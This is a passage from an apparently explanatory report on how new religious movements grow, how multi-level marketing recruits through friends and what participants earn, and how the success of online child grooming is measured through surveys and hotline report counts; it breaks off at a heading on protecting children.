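Even at 40%, the movement has only 29,000 members after a century, which most people would call small. Some of today's new movements may therefore be small mainly because they are young. Small differences in growth rate could also produce a few giant religions and very many tiny ones, without the two groups being wholly different in kind. The growth rates in the table's top and bottom rows differ by less than two percentage points a year, but after three centuries the faster-growing movement is more than a hundred times the size of the other.

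### A count that nobody has made

Stark thought almost all new religious movements are doomed to obscurity from the start. He is probably right, but nobody seems to have measured how the sizes of these movements are distributed. That would require a list of every movement founded in, say, 1950, including those that broke up within months, but reference books mostly list groups that lasted long enough for a scholar to notice them.

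Even groups listed in reference works can be hard to find. A researcher who had worked briefly with Stark tried to contact every small, first-generation movement in a standard encyclopedia of American religions. He concluded in Times and Seasons' *The Early Church, Social Networks, and Conversion* that there were fewer "cults" in the desert than people imagine.

The claim people sometimes make that one new movement in a thousand succeeds doesn't seem to be based on a count of movements. The one-in-a-thousand figure that Stark cites is the success rate of Mormon missionaries' door-to-door calls, which doesn't measure how many new religions survive.

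### What Stark thought success required

Stark noticed that nearly every case study of a new movement described a group that had failed or soon would. He therefore based a theory of success on one that had grown, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (the Mormon church). The version in *Why religious movements succeed or fail* (1996) has ten propositions.

A movement does best where its teaching builds on what people already believe. A Christian who becomes a Latter-day Saint can keep the Bible and add the Book of Mormon, while one who joins Hare Krishna has to replace it with Hindu scripture. Stark and Iannaccone (1997), in *Why the Jehovah's Witnesses Grow so Rapidly*, tested this across 37 countries in sub-Saharan Africa. Witnesses made up a larger share of the population in countries with more Christians (a correlation of 0.43) and a smaller share in those with more Muslims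 (−0.42). Each correlation accounts for less than a fifth of the variation between countries, and laws against converting Muslims may explain some of that better than unfamiliar doctrine does.

Stark also thought a movement should be in moderate tension with society, strict enough to stand out but not so strict that hardly anyone joins. This is difficult to test because nobody has said in advance how strict is too strict. Witnesses refuse blood transfusions, don't vote or celebrate birthdays, and avoid former members. Someone who didn't know how many Witnesses there were might well have judged this excessive. Stark and Iannaccone suggest that visible differences may matter most, since Witnesses dress like their neighbours and can drink alcohol. The Latter-day Saints reduced their tension with society in 1890, when they stopped new plural marriages after the federal government had begun prosecuting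 polygamists.

A movement also needs many volunteers, and leaders whose authority its members accept. New Age groups often lack such leaders, because if everyone's insights are equally valid, nobody can decide who should do what. The Witnesses have a great many volunteers. In 1992 American and Canadian Protestant churches spent more than $2 billion to support about 41,000 missionaries overseas. The Witnesses had nearly 3.3 million active members preaching outside the United States on a budget of $45 million, because almost all of them lived where they preached and supported themselves.

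A movement can also gain members faster than it can develop leaders. In the mid-1990s, a congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses in the Russian city of Murmansk had 800 members, far more than the movement liked. It could not divide because it had only one elder, and nobody else had been a member for more than a year.

Births matter more to a movement's growth than most accounts of recruitment suggest. Christian Science, an American movement that teaches healing through prayer, grew rapidly in its early decades and then went into accelerating decline. Stark attributes the decline to the movement recruiting too many women past childbearing age. Suppose that converts join at 55 on average and live to 80. Once the membership has settled, about one member in 25 dies each year, so the movement needs four converts a year for every 100 members just to stay the same size. That rate is higher than the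 net annual growth early Christianity needed to reach 34 million.

The Amish are the opposite case, because they grow through births and have won hardly any converts for centuries. If a couple has six children and 85% of them join the church, the couple adds about five members to the next generation. The church then grows to about two and a half times its size each generation, or between 3 and 4% a year.

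### How closed groups run out of people to ask

Stark's proposition about friendship is the one most relevant to high-demand groups. A movement needs strong ties among its members, but its members also need friends outside it, because most converts join through someone they know. The sociologist William Bainbridge described groups that lose those outside ties as imploding socially.

The effect is easy to work out with invented numbers. Suppose that each member brings in r new members from among their outside friends and relatives, and that each recruit then does the same. If r is less than 1, each round of recruits is smaller than the last, and the total number who ever join, counting the founders, is

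total = founders ÷ (1 − r).

If each member can invite 20 people, and one in 25 of those joins, then r, the average number of recruits per member, is 0.8. A hundred founders then become 500 people in all, not counting departures. If the group makes newcomers give up their old friends so soon that each invites only five people, r falls to 0.2 and the total is 125, even though the same share of people accept. The movement can keep growing this way only if r is above 1, and only until it begins to run out of new people.

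People with few outside ties seem more likely to join new religious movements, which makes it harder for these movements to grow. Stark points out that converts with no friends have nobody to introduce, so a movement that recruits isolated people has to keep starting again with strangers. Members who were isolated because they found it hard to make friends may also struggle to recruit strangers.

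Leaders may still have good reason to cut a group off from outsiders, since outside friends can encourage a doubting member to leave. The researcher who mapped the early Latter-day Saints notes that organisations often face this trade-off between recruiting people and keeping them. A leader who mainly wants obedience may rather have 50 members with nowhere else to go than 5,000 with friends outside the group. This is probably one of the main reasons the most controlling groups stay small, although it is hard to confirm because few publish membership figures.

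Everton compares surveys from northern California in the 1960s that asked people about their five closest friends. The share with at least three of the five in their own congregation was 22% among members of the least strict Protestant churches, 39% among Mormons and 83% among Seventh-day Adventists. Yet the Adventists had 21.4 million members by 2019, about 9.5 million of whom attended each week, which suggests that closed friendship networks don't always prevent growth. But Californian Adventists may not have been typical of the church elsewhere, and a person can have three close friends in a congregation and still know plenty of people outside it.

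Movements also grow by recruiting strangers. Most approaches to strangers fail, but one that succeeds may open up a network that no existing member could have reached. The map of early Latter-day Saints shows a handful of family clusters, including the Smiths and the Whitmers, and a few people who knew no members before they joined. One of these, Parley Pratt, provided the link to Sidney Rigdon, a preacher who then brought in more than a hundred people from his own congregation. Of 166 early members in Kirtland, Ohio, whose introduction to the church is known, 47% had first heard of it through missionaries or printed material.

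The church's survival in the 1840s depended on doing this on a much larger scale. A lynch mob killed its founder, several groups split away, and many members stayed behind when the rest went west. Stark calculates that without its British converts, the church would have shrunk from about 12,900 members in 1840 to 11,700 in 1850. Counting them, membership tripled to 52,000, and by then six in ten members lived in Britain. Many poor British converts were attracted partly by the prospect of emigrating to America with the church's help, and from 1849 a church fund lent them the fare.

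### Two sets of projections

Stark was confident enough in the theory to publish long-range projections. In 1984 he projected that Latter-day Saint membership, starting from its 1980 level, would reach about 64 million by 2080 if it grew 30% a decade, or about 267 million if it grew 50%. In 1997 he and Iannaccone projected the Witnesses' growth from 1990 at 2% and 4% a year. They thought the higher rate more likely, and it would produce nearly 200 million active Witnesses by 2090.

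The table shows what those rates imply for 2025 and compares the results with two official reports, The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *2025 Statistical Report* (2026) and Jehovah's Witnesses' *2025 Grand Totals* (2025).

| | Low projection for 2025 | High projection for 2025 | Reported for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latter-day Saints, enrolled | 15.1 million | 28.8 million | 17.9 million |
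| Jehovah's Witnesses, active | 7.7 million | 15.2 million | 9.0 million |

Both movements are above the low projection and far below the high one. The Latter-day Saints have done better than Stark's critics usually acknowledge. Their enrolment would have to grow by about 2.3% a year to reach 64 million by 2080. It grew by 2.2% in 2025, although the average from 2009 to 2019 was 1.6%.

The projections looked much better at first. Stark reported that membership had exceeded even his high projection until at least 2003. According to Stewart's *The End of Growth* (2022), two other researchers, Bennion and Young, made a bolder forecast in 1996 that there would be between 36 and 121 million Latter-day Saints by 2020. The church reported 16.7 million. Bennion and Young had noticed that growth had at least halved almost everywhere in the early 1990s, but they assumed it would not fall further.

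From 1850 to 1990, the church's enrolment grew by about 43% a decade, slightly faster than early Christianity in Stark's example. Since then it has grown by about 27% a decade. Even one of the great successes of modern religion kept up the early Christian pace for 14 decades, less than half of the 31 in his example.

### Why the Witnesses slowed down

The Witnesses count only "publishers", members who preach regularly, and print their totals in a yearly report. The next table uses four of these reports: *Worldwide Report* (1996), *Worldwide Report 2005 Grand Totals* (2006), *2018 Grand Totals* (2018) and the report for 2025.

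| Year | Average publishers | Baptisms per 100 publishers | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.95 million | 6.8 | 5% |
| 2005 | 6.39 million | 3.9 | 1.3% |
| 2018 | 8.36 million | 3.4 | 1.4% |
| 2025 | 9.05 million | 3.4 | 2.5% |

The gap between the last two columns roughly measures deaths and departures, though people may begin preaching before they are baptised. Losses were no higher in 2025 than in 1995. Growth was lower because there were half as many baptisms per active member. There were also fewer baptisms in total, even though the movement had almost doubled in size.

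Stark's theory does not easily explain why the Jehovah's Witnesses' growth slowed. Stark and Iannaccone judged that the Witnesses met all ten conditions, and the movement did not become noticeably laxer, less organised or more closed over the following decade. Yet its growth rate fell by about three-quarters. The theory may describe what a movement needs to grow but be of little help in predicting how long the growth will last.

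Stark's theory better explains an earlier setback among Jehovah's Witnesses. He held that religions are safer with doctrines that events cannot disprove, and many Witnesses had expected the world to end in 1975. The failed prophecy did real damage, but only for a few years. Baptisms in the United States fell from about 82,000 in 1975 to 20,000 in 1978, and the number of American publishers (members who actively preach) shrank for two years running. By 1983 that number was growing at nearly 6% a year again.

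A more general weakness is that Stark derived the theory largely from the Latter-day Saints and then tested it on them, much as he and Lofland had tested their seven conditions on the same converts they had derived them from. Lawson (1996) notes in *The Patterns, Sources and Implications of Rapid Church Growth* that Stark's first two case studies were both of very fast-growing groups. Plenty of tiny movements may also have had a familiar doctrine, respected leaders and friendly members. Unless someone counts them, we can't know how much these advantages improve a group's chances of growing.

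### Enrolled and active members

The Latter-day Saints' total of 17.9 million counts the people on the church's records, and far fewer take part. The church's growth figures give some evidence of this. It had 17,509,781 members at the end of 2024, according to LDS Living's *Church growth in 2025* (2026). During 2025 it baptised 385,490 converts and added 91,835 children. If nobody had died or left, it would have had 17,987,106 members at the end of the year, but it reported 17,887,212. So about 100,000 names came off the rolls, or 0.6% of the membership. Roughly 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, so the removals might not even cover the deaths, let alone the people who stopped believing.

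According to Stewart, Latter-day Saints who drift away stay on the church's rolls unless they ask to leave or the church removes them, and the church keeps the records of people it can't find until they would be 110. In the late twentieth century, only about half of American converts and a quarter of those elsewhere were attending church a year after baptism. The number of people who call themselves Latter-day Saints in surveys is about 90% of the official membership in the United States and about 28% in other countries.

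The number of congregations is a better guide to activity than enrolment, because each congregation needs people to run it. Latin America accounted for nearly half of the growth in enrolment between 1999 and 2018, yet the church closed 109 more congregations there than it opened. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Why meteoric LDS Church growth has flamed out* (2023) reports an estimate, based on Stewart's work, that active membership would peak at or just below 6 million.

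The difference also affects Stark's claim about familiar doctrine. By that claim, Witnesses should have the advantage in Christian countries because their teaching is closer to ordinary Christianity. They outnumbered Latter-day Saints by 3.4 to 1 in Europe, but Latter-day Saints outnumbered them by 2.3 to 1 in Latin America. Stark suggested that Latin Americans were less thoroughly Christian than they seemed, and that the Book of Mormon appealed to them because it is set in the Americas. A simpler explanation is that he was probably comparing everyone on the Latter-day Saints' rolls with only the active Witnesses. Stark and Iannaccone thought the Witness figure should be doubled for a fair comparison, which would remove most of the Latin American gap.

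### A record year

The LDS Church gained a record 385,490 converts in 2025, compared with 330,877 in 1990, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *LDS Church sees a record rise in converts* (2026). But the church was less than half as large in 1990, so it gained 4.3 converts per 100 members that year, compared with 2.2 in 2025. Growth from births has fallen even further, from more than 20 children per 1,000 members a year in the 1970s to about five in 2025. The number of congregations rose by only 1.2% in 2025, about half as fast as membership.

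Some scholars think growth slows mainly because countries become richer. Ryan Cragun and Ronald Lawson compared the Latter-day Saints, Witnesses and Adventists across countries and found that all three grew more slowly where income, education and health were better. In Stewart's analysis of 1997 to 2017, an index of these three measures accounted for about half of the variation in Latter-day Saint growth between countries. The church's record in Africa fits this pattern. Enrolment there grew nearly fivefold between 1999 and 2019, and the number of congregations grew more than fourfold.

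Stewart doesn't think this excuses the church, because the other two movements faced the same conditions and grew faster. He also blames its own choices, including hurried baptisms and too little effort to meet new people. Between 1998 and 2009 he surveyed just over 200 people in seven large Eastern European cities. Only 2 to 6% said Mormon missionaries had ever approached them, while about 65% had met Jehovah's Witnesses, often several times. The sample is small, but the difference is too large to be chance. But the Witnesses' baptisms per member fell by more than 40% between 1995 and 2005, so reaching more people evidently did not protect them from the slowdown.

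## What happens when people recruit friends and family into multi-level marketing?

Mormon missionaries do much better when a church member makes the introduction, and multi-level marketing companies also depend on introductions by friends and family. Multi-level marketing means selling through a chain of participants who earn money partly from the sales or purchases of the people they recruit. According to AARP, an American organisation for older people, about one US adult in 13 has tried it.

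### How participants earn money

Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that acts against deceptive business practices, describe the usual arrangement in *Multi-Level Marketing Income Disclosure Statements* (Hudson, Dickey and colleagues, 2024). The company pays participants no wage. They can buy products wholesale and resell them for more, and they can also earn commissions on what their "downline" buys. A downline is the people a participant recruits, the people those recruits bring in, and so on. Participants often pay to join, and many also pay for websites, training and conferences. Some companies require them to buy or sell a minimum amount each month to stay eligible for commissions.

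In a hypothetical plan, each participant must buy $100 of products a month and receives 5% of whatever her downline spends. She needs 20 people below her, each spending $100, before her commissions cover her own purchases. Until then, she comes out ahead only if she resells the products at a profit or would have bought them anyway.

### The line between a sales network and a pyramid scheme

Multi-level marketing companies and pyramid schemes both reward people for bringing in others, but they differ legally in where the money comes from. In a 1975 decision against the cosmetics company Koscot Interplanetary, the FTC set out the test that American courts still use. In a pyramid scheme, people pay for the right to sell a product and to earn recruitment rewards that are unrelated to sales to the product's final users. A company that pays its participants out of sales to genuine customers can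 be legal, however many levels it has.

Amway, which sells health, beauty and household products, passed this test four years later. The FTC (1979) accepted that Amway had rules to make participants sell to real customers. To earn a bonus, they had to resell at least 70% of what they bought each month and show that they had sold to ten retail customers. The agency still ordered Amway to stop fixing prices and misleading recruits about their likely success.

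In September 2026 the FTC and the state of Washington accused Amway and two affiliated training groups of getting around the requirement for real customers. According to *FTC Takes Decisive Action Against Amway* (2026), by the consumer campaign group Truth in Advertising, the complaint alleges that more than three-quarters of the Amway products sold in the United States in recent years went to Amway's own participants, and that the training groups told them to buy a set amount every month. It also alleges that the defendants encouraged participants to fake retail sales. The three organisations agreed to pay $225 million, according to Claims Journal's *Amway, Affiliates Paying $225M to Settle US Claims They Deceived Recruits* (2026), so a court will probably never test the allegations.

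The legal line is hard to draw because participants buy the products themselves. The receipt looks the same whether a participant buys vitamins because she likes them, which makes her a genuine customer, or only to stay eligible for bonuses.

### Why recruits start with people they know

Trainers commonly tell new participants to begin by listing everyone they know, a group the industry calls the "warm market". The company would have to pay for advertising to get a stranger's attention, but a participant's sister will listen without it. She also has some reason to believe what she hears, because the participant has never tried to cheat her before.

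Trust between friends seems to work best for small purchases. In 1990 the marketing researchers Jonathan Frenzen and Harry Davis published a study of home parties, where a host's friends buy household goods. Guests who were closer to the host were more likely to buy something, but closeness had little effect on how much they bought.

Some recruiters also conceal what they are offering, as the early Unification Church did. The Amway complaint alleges that recruiters for the training groups often did not mention Amway at first. They offered a supposedly exclusive chance to learn from a mentor who had become rich enough to stop working in their 20s or 30s. But the opportunity was open to almost anyone who followed the recruiter's instructions, and the actual mentor was usually much less successful.

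The company gets the benefit of this trust for free, but participants sometimes damage their relationships by using it. MagnifyMoney's *MLM Participants Earn Less Than 70 Cents an Hour* reports a survey of about 1,000 participants in which 22% had lied to family and friends, 26% had fought with people close to them and 12% had lost a friendship. Among those who had received money from friends or family, 31% had lost a friendship. The survey can't show whether the money ended the friendships or whether people took money because the business was already going badly.

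### If everyone recruits five people

Suppose that a founder recruits five people, each of them recruits five more, and so on. Then

people at level n = 5ⁿ

everyone so far, including the founder = (5ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) ÷ 4.

| Level below the founder | People at that level | Everyone so far |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,125 | 3,906 |
| 8 | 390,625 | 488,281 |
| 11 | 48.8 million | 61 million |
| 12 | 244 million | 305 million |
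| 14 | 6.1 billion | 7.6 billion |

The eleventh level alone needs about 49 million people. By the twelfth, the scheme has more members than the United States has adults, and the fifteenth level would need more than three times the world's population.

No real company grows like this, because many participants recruit nobody and many leave. Amway had only about 241,000 participants in 2023, more than 60 years after it began, and the country has never run out of recruits. But under the invented plan above, most people spend more than they earn in commissions long before recruits run out. At every stage of growth, four in five people are on the bottom level and have no recruits. People one level up have five recruits and earn $25 a month in commissions, much less than the $100 they spend. Only people at least two levels above the bottom come out ahead on commissions, and they are 4% of the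 total. Adding another level moves existing participants up, but it also brings in so many newcomers that the share stays at 4%.

Each newcomer has one recruiter, so the average number of recruits per participant, counting everyone who ever joined, is always just below one, however good people are at recruiting. For every person who recruits five people, four others must recruit nobody.

Participants run out of friends to recruit long before the country runs out of people. Suppose a woman knows 60 people well enough to ask, and one in 20 joins, so she gets three recruits. Because her friends know one another, many of the people her recruits could ask have already heard the offer from her. If half of each recruit's 60 friends have heard it, each recruit has 30 people left to ask and gets 1.5 recruits on average. If 70% have heard it, each gets 0.9, and every later round will be smaller than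 the one before, as in a religious group whose members each bring in less than one newcomer. A close-knit town or congregation may therefore take up a product quickly and soon tire of it.

Recruiting friends also leaves a participant with fewer customers, because a friend who joins can buy at the wholesale price and may start selling to the same neighbours. Once she has asked everyone she knows, she has to approach strangers, who have no particular reason to trust her.

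In 1974 the FTC found "striking evidence" that Holiday Magic, a cosmetics company, had saturated the market for distributors. Another company, Koscot, had described a future in which 400,000 beauty advisers each earned over $8,000 a year. The judge calculated that this would require $8.6 billion in annual retail sales, but all companies together sold only $5.1 billion of such products.

### What participants earn

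Many multi-level marketing companies publish statements of what participants earn, and Hudson and colleagues reviewed 70 of them in February 2023. They could establish the share of participants who received no payments for 27 companies. This share ranged from under 4% to 90%, and was more than half in 17 companies. They could estimate the share who received $1,000 or less in the year for 33 companies, and it was more than half in all but one.

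Readers of the statements might easily miss how many participants earned nothing. One company reported average earnings of $1,434 for "active" participants, and mentioned lower down that the average for all participants was $834. If inactive participants earned nothing, as the company implied, then 58% of participants were active (834 ÷ 1,434) and the other 42% received nothing.

Most of these figures leave out expenses, which makes participants look better off than they are. Some also leave out profits from reselling products, which makes them look worse off. The DSEF, a foundation linked to the industry, explains that companies usually don't track what participants sell to final customers.

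AARP Foundation's *New Survey Reveals 73 Percent of People who Participate in Network Marketing* (2018) reports that 47% of participants said they had lost money and 27% said they had made none, which leaves about a quarter who made a profit. The survey sampled 601 people who had sold for a multi-level marketing company, according to Over 50 Feeling 40's *Multi-Level Marketing*, a blog post on the study. They answered from memory, and few people keep careful accounts of a part-time business, so the split between small losses and no profit is probably rough.

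Recruiters have promised far more than most participants earn. In April 2026 the FTC (2026) took action against a senior participant who had allegedly told recruits to one company that they would earn "no less than six figures". Fewer than 1% of that company's active participants earned that much in 2023. At another company she had worked with, 77% of active participants had earned nothing. In the Amway case, the training groups allegedly presented the business as a way to make $40,000 a year. About 0.7% of Amway participants received that much in bonuses in 2023, and the median was $139 before expenses.

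The FTC proposed a rule in January 2025 that would ban misleading or unsupported earnings claims in multi-level marketing. Such claims are already illegal, but a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the agency to recover money for the people deceived. The proposal was still pending in mid-2026 (Faye and Zhang, 2026, *FTC Financial Deception Enforcement and Rulemaking Post-AMG Capital*). Business groups oppose it. Gum (2026), of the US Chamber of Commerce, calls concern about deception legitimate but argues that the rule would impose costs on honest companies.

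### How long people stay

Good public figures on dropout are scarce, but two of the statements that Hudson and colleagues reproduce list how long participants had been in the business. At one company, the 43% who earned nothing had typically been in it for about five months, while the tiny group who earned over $200,000 had been in it for more than eight years. However, the company's percentages add up to only 73%, and it did not explain who was missing. At the other company, the median was 12 months for people who earned nothing and 64 months for those who earned over $200,000.

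These figures show how long people had belonged so far, not how long they stayed before quitting. They fit a pattern in which most participants leave quickly and a few successful ones stay. They could also fit a business in which everyone needs years to succeed, but then fewer people should regret having tried it. Two-thirds of participants in the AARP Foundation survey would not join the same company or another one again, the television station WTXL reported. The FTC also alleges that most Amway participants eventually gave up the business.

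### The industry's reply

The Direct Selling Association, the industry's American trade body, says that many participants never wanted to run a business. It counted 14.6 million participants in 2022 and classed 7.9 million of them as "discount buyers", who joined to get products more cheaply. On this view, someone who earns nothing and leaves after six months has not necessarily failed, because they may have wanted only the discount. The industry also says that most of the other participants want only a modest side income. The association's chief executive argues that FTC enforcement is driving companies out of the country and closing off an accessible way to earn money (Grimaldi, 2026).

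Some participants surely do join for the discount. But Hudson and colleagues note that the association counted another 33.1 million people as "preferred customers", and ask why discount buyers would sign up as participants when they could have become preferred customers instead. At least 16 of the 70 companies classed everyone who earned or sold nothing as a customer or as inactive, so someone who tried hard to sell and failed would be counted as one or the other. In the AARP Foundation survey, 90% said they had joined to make money, but the survey was aimed at people who had been sellers and may have missed those who thought of themselves as customers. Companies could settle much of this by asking people, on the day they sign up, why they are joining.

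### The likeness to high-demand groups

Multi-level marketing most resembles a high-demand group among its committed participants. In a 2000 ethnographic study, the management scholar Michael Pratt described how Amway distributors learned to dwell on the gap between their present lives and the ones they dreamed of, and to look to the business and their mentors to close it. The organisation encouraged ties with supportive members and helped shield participants from sceptical friends and relatives. Some participants became ambivalent or hostile instead. Commitment can also escalate, as it does in religious groups, from a starter kit to monthly orders and then to courses and conferences.

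Participants also learn to blame themselves when they fail. In 64 of the 70 statements Hudson and colleagues read, the companies linked income to effort, skill or personal qualities such as leadership. One company wrote that "the harder you work, the more money you will earn". None said plainly that too many sellers in one area could limit earnings. Most participants would still have few or no recruits if they all worked twice as hard, so effort can't explain why so many fail, though it may well explain why one does better than another. A participant who accepts the company's explanation will treat her losses as a reason to try harder, much as members of the coaching programme in Victoria put their criticisms down to personal "blocks".

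People usually lose less by leaving a multi-level marketing company than by leaving a high-demand group. Most participants work at it part-time, and their homes, main jobs and families don't depend on it. They can usually quit by not placing the next order. They can also check within months whether they are making the money they were promised, whereas a member who was promised salvation can't test that promise so soon. A convert to a high-demand group often makes new friends there and may lose them all on leaving, but a participant in multi-level marketing usually knew her recruiter long before joining, so the relationship will probably continue if she quits.

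## How often does online grooming of children succeed?

In grooming, an adult builds trust with a child in order to abuse them. Like recruiters, adults who groom children online often work through a personal relationship, and most of their approaches fail. The similarity ends there, because a child cannot consent to abuse. A groomed child has not joined or converted to anything, and an offender's "success" is a crime against the child.

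Researchers describe grooming as a process of contact, trust, isolation and abuse, though the order varies and some offenders skip the trust-building. Offenders often skip it in financial sextortion, in which they threaten to share a sexual image of the victim unless the victim pays. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) collects reports of such crimes in the United States. One of its officials said in Axios' *AI's darkest turn* (2025) that offenders used to be in contact with a child for days or even years, but that financial sextortion can now be much faster.

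### Why nobody can state a success rate

To calculate a success rate, researchers would need to know how many children a set of offenders approached and how many of those children they abused. No source covers both. Police files mostly contain the cases that went furthest, because a child who ignores a message has little reason to report it. Surveys of young people include ignored messages, but usually record little about what followed. Offenders could supply both numbers, but they have good reason to lie and few of them talk to researchers. *Understanding and Deterring Online Child Grooming* (Wefers, Dieseth and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with only 14 men.

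Anonymous surveys reach more offenders. Salter, Whitten and colleagues questioned about 4,900 men in late 2022 for *Identifying the Demographic and Internet Use Characteristics of Technology-Facilitated Child Sex Offenders* (2026). In Australia, 4.3% said that as adults they had flirted or had a sexual conversation online with someone under 18, compared with 3.7% in the UK and 5.9% in the United States. The question would count an 18-year-old who flirted with a 17-year-old. A few careless answers can also inflate the figure for a rare behaviour, although the researchers excluded men who failed an attention check. The men answered only yes or no, so the survey doesn't show how many children each man had contacted or how many had replied.

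Studies differ on whether offenders are strangers. *Tagungsbericht* (Franz, 2026), a report on a criminology conference, describes a study of German police files from 2019 and 2020 in which offenders rarely knew the child beforehand. But in the American survey reported in *Prevalence of Online Sexual Offenses Against Children in the US* (Finkelhor, Turner and Colburn, 2022), about 80% of those who had experienced online grooming knew the adult offline.

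Definitions probably explain much of this gap. Finkelhor and his co-authors counted an unwanted approach as grooming only if the young person knew or presumed that it came from an adult, which leaves out most anonymous messages. They also counted sexual conversations with an adult at least five years older, even if the young person had wanted them at the time. A 20-year-old who exploits a 14-year-old from the same town would be counted, though the case has little in common with a message from a stranger. *Measuring Technology-Facilitated Sexual Violence and Abuse*, a review of 218 questionnaires, found only 13 that covered grooming at all.

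The rate also depends on whether researchers count children or messages. If a girl ignores 20 messages and an adult harms her after the 21st, the rate is 100% per child approached but about 5% per message.

### How many children receive unwanted contact

*Into the Light Index* (Stevenson, Krzeczkowska and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 147 studies from 60 countries, gives the broadest recent estimate. Its definition of online solicitation covers any unwanted or pressured sexual interaction, even a single crude question, and includes approaches by other children. Three national surveys ask narrower questions. Finkelhor and his co-authors surveyed 2,639 Americans aged 18 to 28 about their childhoods. Landesanstalt für Medien NRW, a German media regulator, commissioned a survey of 2,041 children aged 8 to 17 for *Kinder und Jugendliche als Opfer von Cybergrooming* (2025). The UK's Office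 for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) reports on a survey of 6,031 children in England and Wales, which asked only those aged 13 to 15 about sexual messages.

| Source | Period | What counted | Share of children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and colleagues | Before 18 | Solicitation by anyone | 26.6% |
| Stevenson and colleagues | Past year | Solicitation by anyone | 6.7% |
| Finkelhor and colleagues | Before 18 | Unwanted sexual talk, questions or requests from anyone | 22.5% |
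| Landesanstalt für Medien NRW | Ever, ages 8–17 | Any of five kinds of approach by an adult | 24% |
| ONS | Past year, ages 13–15 | A sexual message from anyone | 12% |
| ONS | Past year, ages 13–15 | A sexual message from an adult | About 2% |

The last figure follows from the one above it, since 19% of the children who had received a sexual message had received one from an adult. 71% had received one from someone of about their own age, so any figure that includes messages from other children is a poor measure of grooming.

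None of these numbers is very precise. The meta-analysis's 26.6% could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 36%. Two earlier meta-analyses put unwanted solicitation at only 11% and about 15%, according to the reviews *The Role of Technology in the Perpetration of Childhood Sexual Abuse* and *Analysis of selected digital risks*. Only a fifth of the Americans whom Finkelhor and his co-authors invited completed the survey. The oldest had turned 18 by about 2011, so some of their answers describe an internet rather different from today's.

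The surveys don't show a steady rise, at least in Germany. The share of children who had been approached by an adult was 28% in 2021, 21% in 2023 and 24% in 2025.

### From first contact to images and meetings

Most unwanted contact seems to end quickly. In the American survey, about three-quarters of the solicitations were so brief that the young person learned little about the sender. Most of the German children whom an adult had approached said they had blocked the adult and broken off contact. But more than a quarter had received a threat from an adult they had met online, so the contact was not always easy to end.

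*Online sexual abuse of adolescents by a perpetrator met online* (Jonsson, Fredlund and colleagues, 2019) analysed answers from 5,715 Swedish students, whose average age was 18. In the previous year, 330 (5.8%) had had sexual contact online with someone they had met there. Of these, 32 had felt persuaded, pressed or coerced, which is 0.6% of all the students. This figure doesn't measure grooming, because some students had met people their own age and many were already adults. It may also understate abuse among those who were still children, since an adult can abuse a child who doesn't feel pressed.

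The American survey comes closest to measuring how often pressure for sexual images succeeds, because it asked the same people about both the pressure and the result. Of all respondents, 10.3% said that before they were 18 someone had threatened them, tried to force them or strongly pressured them to provide sexual images. Only 1.6% described an episode in which they had provided one, which suggests that about one in six of those pressured gave in. Partners and schoolmates applied much of this pressure, so the rate for adult groomers could be higher or lower. The survey may also have missed some images, because some people will have kept quiet about sending one and the researchers asked for details of no more than two episodes per person.

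The survey's broader category of "self-produced" abuse images, at 7.2%, doesn't measure grooming either, because it includes pictures that a teenager willingly sent to a boyfriend or girlfriend who then passed them on.

In-person meetings are even harder to count. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Crime survey raises safety concerns over online activity of children* reports that in England and Wales in 2022–23, 19.2% of children had exchanged messages with someone they had never met and 4.4% had met up in person. *Czech Adolescents' Face-to-Face Meetings With People from the Internet* reports that about 30% of the 2,500 adolescents surveyed had met an internet contact in person at least once. Both surveys include meetings with other young people, most of which were presumably harmless.

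NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* covers meetings with offenders more directly. In 2025 the centre received 1.4 million reports of online enticement, which means communicating online with someone believed to be a child in order to commit a sexual offence or abduction. In just over 800 of them, an offender had travelled to meet a child. That is about one report in 1,750, but it is not a success rate, because technology companies file nearly all reports to the centre and often can't know what happened after a conversation they detected. An offender can also do a child serious harm without meeting them.

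### What the report counts show

Reports to hotlines and police have risen fast. NCMEC's 1.4 million enticement reports were 158% more than in 2024, but much of that increase is due to the US REPORT Act of 2024, which requires companies to report enticement. Changes in reporting can also lower the numbers. NCMEC's total across all categories fell in 2024, yet its systems still flagged more than 1,400 reports a day that suggested a child was in imminent danger, as Coffren (2025) told a US Senate committee.

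NCMEC (2026) counted more than 50,000 reports of financial sextortion in 2025, up from more than 36,000 the year before. It knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States who have taken their own lives after being victims of this crime. In the UK, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*, the foundation's removal service had already received more reports in 2026 than in all of 2025, and 95% of the 2026 reports involved boys.

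The surveys, unlike the recent reports, suggest that girls are more at risk than boys. In the American survey, 5.5% of women and 1.5% of men recalled a threat to share their sexual images. The survey and the reports can both be right, because the survey counted every such threat, including those from former partners, while the reports are mostly about demands for money. The survey also dates from 2021, the year before NCMEC began tracking financial sextortion.

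The figures for AI need even more care. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, but more than 1.1 million of these came from Amazon, which had detected suspected abuse images in data for training AI systems. Those reports contained no usable information about offenders or victims. About 182,000 others involved people who had possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse images. Such images can do great harm to real children, but these counts don't show how often anyone used AI to groom a child.

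None of these counts measures prevalence, the share of children affected. One person can prompt many reports, and many children never tell anyone. *Uncovering the true scale of online child sexual abuse in Scotland* (O'Neill, 2026) describes an estimate that 90,000 Scottish children experienced online solicitation in a year, far more than the recorded figures suggest. *Online harm and abuse*, a briefing from the British children's charity NSPCC, puts child sexual abuse offences with an online element at just over 9,000 in 2023/24. A rise in reports can be good news. Danish police received more grooming reports in the first three quarters of 2026 than in all of 2025, and an expert quoted in *Antallet af grooming-anmeldelser er eksploderet* (Jensen, 2026) called the increase positive.

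### What protects children

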